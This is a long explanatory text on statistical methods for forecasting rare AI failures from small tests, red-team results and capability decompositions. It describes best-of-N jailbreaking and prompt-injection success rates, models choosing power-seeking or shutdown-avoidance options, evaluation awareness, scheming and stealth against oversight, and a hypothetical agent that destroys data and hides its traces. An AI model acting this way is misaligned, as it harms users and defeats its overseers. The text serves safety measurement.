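The Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecasts in 72%.

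The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08. In a summary of the work for general readers, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000.

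They also forecast behaviour frequency and aggregate risk, and ran a second set of experiments on misaligned actions. In those experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned option under the worst one. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

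| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Harmful answers: behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Harmful answers: aggregate risk | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11) | 4.1 (12,500) |

The log-normal method does worst on behaviour frequency because a modest error in probability produces a large error in frequency. In the coding-agent example, the probability of deletion rises from 0.02 to 0.05 as tasks become ten times rarer. A forecaster whose probabilities are too low by a factor of 2.6 would therefore underestimate the frequency of tasks with at least a 0.02 probability of deletion by a factor of ten.

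For the frequency of harmful answers, Jones and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from many random test sets. This halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, from 0.80 to 0.38 powers of ten, but hardly changed the log-normal method's. Much of the Gumbel-tail error therefore comes from chance in which queries a test set includes, while the log-normal method errs consistently across test sets. A company with only one test set can't average in this way, so the 0.80 figure applies to it.

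The very small errors for the worst system prompt are less impressive than they look, because a probability that is already high cannot be wrong by a large factor. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the test makes the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option. In those cases, the average gap between forecast and actual probability was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal, compared with 0.05 and 0.12 over all questions. The researchers add that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

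One experiment came closer to the company's situation. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information, instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no query in the larger set would be riskier than the riskiest test query gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. The method correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which no test query succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did.

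None of these forecasts covers more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test, because checking a forecast against actual results for billions of queries would be impractical. The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers adapt to a model and customers find new uses for it. For each substance, one model following one set of instructions wrote all the queries, so they probably varied less than real requests do.

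### Noise and curvature

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the method's errors come from. They split the error in forecasting the highest risk score into three parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

There would be noise even if the tail were perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores in a test vary by luck. The highest one is also, on average, further into the tail than the method assumes, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast. When the method forecasts the highest score among 100 times as many tasks as the test contained, its average forecast equals the highest score to expect among about 460 times as many. This is consistent with an experiment in which Jones and colleagues noticed that forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

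Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but not the scatter. For a test of 44 tasks and a deployment of 891, the typical error was as large as the change in risk from having 25 times as many tasks. Even the best possible formula of this type, using the same ten scores, would have a typical error as large as the change from having about ten times as many.

Curvature error comes from fitting a straight line to a tail that is curved. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter. Using the 50 highest scores instead of ten would reduce the noise, but curvature would matter more because the line would have to fit a longer stretch of the tail. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, which can bend either way, may reduce the curvature error, but it requires estimating another parameter from little data.

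Forecasts can be too high or too low, depending on the score. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the highest value of each of five scores among 50,000 conversations. On average, the forecasts were too high for four scores, including reply length and a toxicity rating, and too low for the fifth. They think three of the four overestimates occurred because the scores had a ceiling and the fitted line extended beyond it.

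### Kinds of input missing from the test

The third part of the error arises when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of task that the test happens to lack. If a fraction ε of tasks are of this kind, the chance that a test of M tasks contains none while a deployment of N tasks contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose that 1 task in 100,000 asks the coding agent to merge two customers' databases, and that these tasks are far more dangerous than any others. The company's 10,000 test tasks have about a 90% chance of containing none, while a month of real use would contain about 100. If the test tasks contain none, the ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary tasks, and the forecast would be based only on those.

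A better forecaster could not solve this. Two agents could behave identically on every ordinary task, but one always deletes data when it merges databases and the other never does. A test without any merges would give both agents the same scores. Any method that uses only those scores must then give both the same forecast, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them. A safety margin does not help much either, because the risk on the missing tasks could be as high as 100%, and a margin sure to cover that would raise every forecast to nearly 100%.

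In their summary, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting from the pattern how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and measurements above that layer would not show the drop.

Adding a few merge tasks to the test would reveal the danger but could make the forecast erratic, because the line would depend on how many of them were among the ten highest scores. The line describes merges properly only when nearly all of those ten scores come from them. If merges are 1 task in 100,000, random testing would need well over a million tasks to reach that point. The company would do better to test merges separately, then combine the results with those from other tasks, weighted by how often customers ask for each kind.

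Schwarzer and Niekum looked for underestimates on real requests, using 85,601 WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 prompts, and for each deployment size they repeated the forecast 200 times with new random draws.

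For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These results count against the method, but the test was very small, with 44 prompts, and judging the method at its worst deployment size is unfavourable to it. When Schwarzer and Niekum ran larger tests of one Qwen model with a similar score, always forecasting for ten times as many prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. An opening swear word is also a much simpler event than a harmful reply. Still, the experiment shows that the method can underestimate risk on requests from real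 users, even when nobody designed the test to make it fail.

Distribution shift can be an extreme version of the same problem, in which the test draws from a source that never includes the dangerous kind of task. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny shift can cause this. If a change in customers' habits adds two new tasks in every 10 million, standard measures of the difference between test and real use would barely change, but the risk of the 1-in-10-million task could rise to any level.

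If a company has reason to believe that high-risk tasks are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, it can allow for this shift in the tail by forecasting for ten times as many tasks. In the earlier example, the probability for the riskiest task in a month would rise from 0.11 to 0.19. The company's evidence for the factor of ten would have to come from what it knows about its customers, because the test scores contain no information about that factor.

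### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. The shape of the tail depends on how the model behaves, so further training can alter it. They repeatedly split a large collection of tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, then adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

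A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. In an early experiment, the training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a task's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

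They tested this on a password game, in which a small language model is given a secret word and must never reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before training, and after training it was wrong by a factor of less than 2 on new passwords that were not used in training. The squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced this error by a factor of six at most.

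The training also cut the highest probability of revealing the password by a factor of about 10^40. The failure has practically disappeared in this model, which matters more than the improved forecast.

The second test used a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 1 in 650 grid layouts contains many traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, slightly less than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a higher reward. The new training did better only after a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. If ordinary training already makes an agent much safer, training it to be forecastable may add little.

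Part of the gain also comes from compression. If training brings all the highest risk scores closer together, any forecast will be closer to the truth, even if the tail is no straighter than before. On a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after one adjustment for compression, the forecast was about five times worse than before training. The unadjusted forecast is more accurate, but it is for a model that has changed greatly, so the company could not rely on tests it ran before the training.

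A gentler version limits both compression and changes to the risk scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts not used in training. In one set with a large initial error, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 30 to about 4. These gains are much smaller than in the main experiment, but most or all of the improvement remained after the adjustment for compression.

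Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password a little later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of which revealed it only after the first token. The model trained against the score never revealed it, and neither did a model with ordinary safety training.

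Their first attempt on toxic prompts failed for a different reason. They had applied the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour to the token that opens the model's private reasoning instead of the one that begins its reply. Forecast errors fell in all 12 training runs. But when the researchers asked three of the trained models 16 ordinary questions each, none gave a usable answer, and most replies were strings of asterisks. A model that replies this way never starts with an offensive word, so its score looks excellent. Ordinary safety training with the same misplaced penalty did the same damage. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

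To train its coding agent this way, the company would need risk scores for a collection of tasks as large as the deployment it wanted to simulate. It would take these measurements once, in the hope of making later forecasts from small tests. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the scores covered a single token or a short simulated episode instead of a long coding run. The collection would also have to include the rare dangerous tasks. If it contained no database merges, the training would not target how the agent handles them, and the forecast could still miss that risk.

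## Using red-team results to estimate failure rates

Random tests seldom include the rarest dangerous tasks, so developers ask red teams to search for them. Red-team enrichment means filling a test set with cases that someone searched for or selected because they cause failures. Suppose the company's red team writes 200 tasks for the coding agent, and the agent deletes production data in 40 of them. The company can learn from the 40 logs how many ways deletions happen and how much data a customer would lose. But the 20% failure rate depends on how well the red team searched. A more skilled team might have made the same agent fail in 50% of tasks, and customers would be no more likely to lose data.

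The security company Gray Swan tests agents for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Its results show how much the choice of cases matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 4.8% of cases. The Decoder reported 2.0% for the same model on an earlier version of the benchmark. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and some test settings also changed. Neither figure estimates how often agents obey hidden instructions in ordinary use, where most emails contain no attack.

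Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Models that people attacked in Gray Swan's competitions do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to those models, so Anthropic now leaves them out. The same problem would arise if the red team developed the 200 tasks on one version of the agent and reused them on the next. The new version would probably look safer even if it was not.

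### What the company knows about selection

The conclusions we can draw from an enriched set of cases depend on how much more likely some cases were than others to be included.

| What the company knows | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| The selection odds of every case | The base rate |
| The base rate in use, but not the selection odds | The risk of a particular task |
| Neither | Which failures exist, and sometimes an upper bound on their rate |

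If a program drew the cases from a log with known probabilities, the company can recover the base rate using importance sampling weights. A red team that writes tasks by hand has no such probabilities, so the company needs another source for the base rate.

### Correcting a predictor for the base rate

Political scientists have a similar problem with wars. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a data set with one record for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of its 303,814 records (0.34%) are of pairs at war. King and Zeng recommend studying all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which epidemiologists call a case-control design. This could save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data. Adding more peaceful pairs helps little once there are two to five times as many of them as wars.

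A logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can still learn from such data how each feature changes the odds of war. But the probabilities it reports are far too high, because wars are much more common in the data than in the world. The correction multiplies the odds:

odds in use = reported odds × [τ/(1 − τ)] / [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]

Here τ is the share of failures in real use and ȳ is their share in the training data. Suppose the company trains a predictor on data in which 20% of the cases are failures, and the predictor gives a new task a 0.9 probability of failure. The reported odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the odds of failure in the training data are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the base rate in use is 1 in 10,000, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0036, which is a probability of about 0.4%. The reported odds are 2,500 times too high because a failing task was 2,500 times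 as likely as a harmless one to enter the training data.

The correction requires that tasks were selected only by whether they failed. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the general population. The patients also differ in that they seek medical care, and a model fitted to the data could wrongly attribute the cancer to that difference. The same problem arises if the company compares red-team failures with ordinary customer tasks. The predictor might learn to recognise the red team's writing style, which would not help it identify dangerous customer tasks.

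King and Zeng suggest drawing the comparison group from people who had the same cancer test and turned out to be healthy. The company's equivalent would be red-team tasks that the agent completed safely. The predictor would then apply only to red-team tasks, and τ would have to be the failure rate among tasks of that kind.

Logistic regression also tends to underestimate probabilities when the data contain few failures. In a simplified case that King and Zeng work out, the odds are too low by about 22% with two failures and about 1% with 40. This error is small compared with the effect of τ.

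The correction works well for failures that the company has already counted. It measured unrequested file changes at 2% of tasks. If it trains a predictor of file changes on data where 20% of the cases are failures, a reported 0.9 becomes a probability of about 42%. But nobody has seen a deletion in use, and the correction needs the base rate that the company is trying to find. A task with a reported 0.9 has a 0.4% chance of ending in a deletion if the company assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and a 0.004% chance if it assumes 1 in a million. The red-team data fit both assumptions equally well. Averaging the corrected probabilities over all real tasks does not help, since the result is roughly the base rate the company assumed.

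The company can still use a range for τ. Software documentation from IQSS, a social science institute at Harvard, describes a version of the correction that accepts a lower and an upper limit. The 10,000 random tasks without a deletion give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, so the task with a score of 0.9 has at most about a 1% chance of ending in a deletion. Whatever the value of τ, the odds of deletion are 36 times as high for a task with a score of 0.9 as for one with a score of 0.2, so the company can still use the predictor to choose which tasks people should examine first.

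### Labelling logs in two phases

Once customers use the agent, even in a small trial, the company can estimate the base rate from its logs. In the first phase, a cheap predictor scores every run and sorts the runs into bands, which statisticians call strata. In the second, experts label a random sample from each band, with more from the high-scoring ones. The estimate is

base rate = Σ (share of all runs in the band) × (share of its labelled runs that failed)

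Suppose a trial has a million runs, and the predictor puts 10,000 of them in the high band. Experts label 5,000 runs from each band and find 20 deletions in the high band and none in the low one. The estimate is then 40 deletions in the million runs, but by the rule of three, the low band could contain up to about 600 more.

The predictor does not need to be calibrated, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out for a similar method of auditing AI answers. The score only sorts the cases into bands, and random sampling within each band makes the estimate valid. If experts instead labelled whichever 10,000 runs looked interesting and found 20 deletions, they would know only that the million runs contained between 20 and 990,020 deletions.

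Pinterest's daily measurements of rule-breaking content use a continuous version of this idea. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

(number of views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, even those with very low scores. Pinterest uses 1 for both exponents and labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone.

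Absolute rates at Pinterest are confidential, so Dobi and colleagues tested the settings on simulated content, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because the few low-scoring violations that entered the sample had very large weights.

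The researchers also made the simulated risk score worse at telling violations from other content. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval became up to 63% wider. A poor predictor does less harm here than in the earlier importance sampling example, because even a sample with 0.8% violations contains 80 of them. The company would have far fewer deletions in its sample. If 1 run in 100,000 ended in a deletion, 100,000 labels with Pinterest's best improvement would include about 11. At 1 in 10 million, the company would find about one deletion in nine days of labelling 100,000 runs a day.

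Labels can also calibrate risk scores, which are cheaper to produce. A companion paper, *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), uses labelled samples to convert the scores into violation rates, then applies the conversion to unlabelled content. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the label-based estimate 92% of the time. That is a good result for violations common enough to measure every day, but for deletions the company would have too few labelled failures to work out the conversion.

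### Success against the number of attempts

Two-phase sampling measures what customers do now, but an attacker can repeat a request until it works. Hughes, Price and colleagues studied this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using an automated attack that tries random variations of a harmful request. If ASR(N) is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, their results followed the approximate law

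−ln ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the decline follows a power law. If each attempt at a single request has a chance p of success, the chance that none of N attempts succeeds is (1 − p)^N, which falls much faster than the power law predicts. The slower decline comes from averaging over requests with very different values of p, some of which succeed within a few attempts while others take many more.

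Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this explanation to make forecasts. They made n attempts at each request and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the requests' chances of success. One parameter of the curve, α, determines how quickly resistance falls:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

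For example, if 30% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 15% will resist 1,000.

A test of the formula covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic judges. The formula's forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that estimates each request's chance of success separately. The simpler method's forecasts were too low in nearly every case because it gives a request that failed in all 100 attempts a zero chance of succeeding.

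Results from a single attempt can also be misleading about which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack based on random variations was less successful than a trained attack on the first attempt, but more successful by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack on 75%. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters describe the chosen set of requests and may not apply to others.

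Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the law. In tests of five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose slowly with the number of attempts. A fixed exponent would therefore overestimate how many requests a model still resists when an attacker is very persistent. Other researchers had reported that resistance eventually falls exponentially, but Biroli argues that this could reflect the limited number of requests in a benchmark, because the average behaves like a single request once only the last few hard ones remain. A five-parameter statistical model fitted to results from at most 100 attempts predicted the results at 10,000. Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack on each AI model until 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded, so the experiments test the shape of the curve and not how safe the models are.

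Attackers who adapt to a model's replies also get most of their successes early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of one adaptive method's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer.

Anthropic's tests of agents show how much the result depends on what the tester counts. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios, without one of Anthropic's product safeguards, which checks incoming content for hidden instructions:

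| Model (with reasoning on) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

If every scenario had carried the same 9.26% risk, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have produced at least one success in all 40. No attempt succeeded in nine of them, which shows that the risk was concentrated in some scenarios. Attempts succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but they succeeded at least once in only slightly more scenarios. As with worst-query risk, the number of scenarios with at least one success matters more when an attacker can retry.

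Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

These curves give the chance that an attacker succeeds within N attempts, so a forecast also needs the number of attackers and how many attempts each one gets. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. If 1,000 people a month attacked the coding agent with similar success, the company could expect about ten successful attacks when each person makes 15 attempts, and about one if it blocks each person after the first attempt. Anthropic notes that its automated attacker has advantages real attackers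 usually lack. It trained on the test scenarios and can make 200 attempts without being blocked.

### Errors of optimised search

An optimised search looks for inputs that cause failure, even ones that people are very unlikely to use. It might find a string of 300 random-looking characters that always makes a coding agent delete a database. No customer would type that string by accident, so it adds practically nothing to the forecast of accidental deletions. A company that counted every discovery equally would overestimate the failure rate.

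The same string becomes important if someone publishes it, because attackers can then copy it as often as they like. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every agent vulnerable to it. How often such attacks happen depends on what attackers want and what they share, and past customer logs contain little information about either.

A search can also miss whole failure modes, as splitting and importance sampling can, which makes the estimate too low. A red team that varies only the customer's message will never find a deletion caused by an old clean-up script. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one. The two errors do not cancel out, because the number of strange inputs a search finds is unrelated to the number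 of ordinary dangers it misses.

The company can roughly estimate how many failure modes it has missed by using two red teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's modes. If it also found half of all modes, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will probably be too low, because red teams tend to use similar methods and so find the same modes.

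### When an enriched set supports an upper bound

An enriched set in which the agent never fails can sometimes limit the base rate even if the selection odds are unknown. Let c be the largest factor by which any kind of task is more common in real use than in the set. Then

base rate ≤ c × failure rate in the enriched set

If the set leaves out one kind of task, c is infinite and there is no bound. The company can avoid this by adding random tasks. Suppose it combines 10,000 red-team tasks with 10,000 random ones and sees no deletions. Every kind of task is then at least half as common in the set as in real use, so c is at most 2. The rule of three limits the failure rate in the set to 3 in 20,000, and doubling that gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 for real use. The red-team tasks don't improve the bound, because the random tasks alone would have given the same one.

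Red-team tasks can lower the upper bound on the deletion rate only if the company assumes that they are more likely than real tasks to cause a deletion. If they are at least 100 times as likely on average, 10,000 of them without a deletion limit the rate in real tasks to 3 in a million, or 30 deletions a month. The company can look for evidence of this factor in a milder failure. In the earlier example, in 16 of 10,000 random tasks, or 0.16%, the agent wrote a command that would erase a live database. If it does so in 16% of red-team tasks, the factor for this failure is 100. Using the same factor for deletions is severity extrapolation, and it fails if customers' tasks contain a danger that the red team never thought of.

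The company can estimate an upper bound on how often attacks succeed by multiplying a bound on their success rate by a bound on how often they occur. The Decoder reported that prompt injection failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. If these were independent draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate for scenarios of that kind. If at most 1 browsing session in 1,000 contains an attack, attacks succeed in at most about 2.3 sessions in 100,000. This holds only if real attacks are no more effective than the ones in the test.

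As with mild failure rates, the bound will be too low if the agent recognises the tasks as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. The company can reduce this risk by taking real tasks from its logs, changing only the detail that makes them dangerous, and running them in a copy of the customer's system.

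## Forecasting a catastrophe from the capabilities it requires

Red-team results, weighted samples and tail curves all start from failures, or from cases with a measurable risk of failure. For some catastrophes, we have neither. Suppose the company fears that the coding agent might deliberately destroy a customer's database, disable every backup and hide what it did until no good copy is left. Nobody has seen the agent do anything like this, and its test logs contain no near misses.

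The company can still work out what such an event would require. A capability ingredient is a skill or disposition, measurable by itself, that a catastrophe would need. The probability of the whole event is then a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success at each required step | attempt and earlier steps) × P(safeguards fail | all of these)

The table gives invented values for the coding agent.

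| Factor | How the company could measure it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has access to the database and its backups | Count such runs in customer logs | 1 in 1,000 |
| It tries to destroy the data | Stage 3,000 such opportunities and see no attempt | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| It disables every backup | Order it to do so in a sandbox | 0.2 |
| It hides the evidence | Order it to do so in a sandbox | 0.1 |
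| The company's monitoring misses it | Have a red team play the part of the agent | 0.1 |

Ordering the agent to do the damage tests whether it can, separately from whether it would choose to. Multiplying the probabilities gives 2 in a billion per task, or 0.02 catastrophes a month at 10 million tasks a month, which is about one every four years. By the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 billion runs without a catastrophe to support the same figure by counting, while the decomposition needs only a few thousand staged trials.

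Each value must be measured on runs that got through all the earlier rows, which is hard to arrange. The monitor might miss 1 in 10 dangerous commands in ordinary tests, but 9 in 10 from an agent skilled enough to erase its traces. Using the second rate would raise the forecast to 0.18 a month, or about two catastrophes a year. Multilevel splitting avoids this mistake because each stage continues from runs that reached it, whereas a capability test usually starts afresh.

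### Steps that succeed together

Suppose a catastrophe takes five steps, and in separate tests the agent succeeds at each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five with a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Now suppose runs come in two kinds. In a fifth of them the agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, and in the rest with probability 0.15. The average success rate at each step is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, so separate tests would give the same five results as before. But the chance of completing all five steps is

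0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 11.8%

This is nearly 50 times the figure for independent steps. Almost every run that completes the task is of the capable kind, and each step filters out more of the others, so the success rate rises along the way:

| Step | Success rate in separate tests | Success rate among runs that completed the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 30% | 83% |
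| 4 | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 30% | 90% |

A single difference between an agent's runs can easily affect its chances at several steps of a catastrophe. In a run where it happens to have an administrator's password, the agent will find it easier to locate the backups, disable them and clear the logs. Differences between versions of the agent have the same effect, because a version that plans well will do better at every step that needs planning.

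If an AI succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time, the probability that it succeeds at all five could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how the steps are related. The company can narrow this range by testing some of the steps in sequence in the same runs, even if it cannot test all five together.

### The milestone and expert best-of-N methods

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models and tried to estimate small probabilities of success. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, reasoning about themselves, and self-proliferation (the skills an AI system would need to acquire resources and keep itself running). The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. On the harder tasks, the agents rarely or never succeeded from start to finish,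 so there were too few successes to estimate a success rate by counting them.

The milestone method divides a task into stages. If the agent fails a stage, the tester puts it in the position it would have reached had it succeeded and lets it continue, so every stage gets its own success rate. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes N possible actions at a difficult point and a human expert picks the best. The run continues from there, and often succeeds at something the model would almost never achieve alone. The estimate must then correct for the expert's help, most simply by assuming that the model had a 1 in N chance of making each choice unaided.

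Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Both gave estimates that varied less from one test to the next than simply counting successes did. But the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and more severely.

The milestone method assumes that every successful run passes through the chosen stages, and that success at a stage doesn't depend on how the agent got there. An agent that finds a shortcut breaks the first assumption, and the two kinds of run in the earlier example break the second. Suppose the company makes 20 attempts at each of five stages. If the stages are independent, the standard error of the estimate is about 86% of the true rate, compared with about 200% for 100 attempts at the whole task. If instead a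 fifth of runs are capable, 100 attempts at the whole task would include about 12 successes, but a milestone test that starts each stage with a fresh run would still give about 0.24%, however many attempts the company added.

Højmark and colleagues blame the larger error of expert best-of-N on its correction for the expert's help. The correction multiplies the estimate by 1/N each time the expert chooses, which assumes that only one of the N proposed actions would have worked. Suppose the expert chooses from ten actions at each of six points, and five of the ten would have worked each time. The model's real chance of getting through all six points is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, but the estimate is 1 in a million.

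Both methods therefore make a model look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues recommended drawing on established Monte Carlo estimation methods, including splitting and importance sampling.

By 2026 evaluators mostly struggled to find tasks that the best models could not do, whereas earlier they had struggled to measure success rates close to zero. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks. But it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting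 several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue.

Another METR publication, a June 2026 progress report, lists broader kinds of evidence. One is a set of eight open-ended challenges, which range from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Another is public information about what AI systems do in practice. METR also considers "noteworthy absences of evidence", such as a feat that nobody has reported. Such an absence resembles a test with no failures, except that nobody knows how many people tried or how hard they tried. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

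### Stealth and situational awareness

An AI system is scheming if it knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A scheming model would try to behave well whenever it might be caught, so observing its behaviour is a poor way to estimate the risk. DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) instead tests for two abilities a model would need to scheme successfully. Five evaluations measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and use that knowledge to reach a goal.

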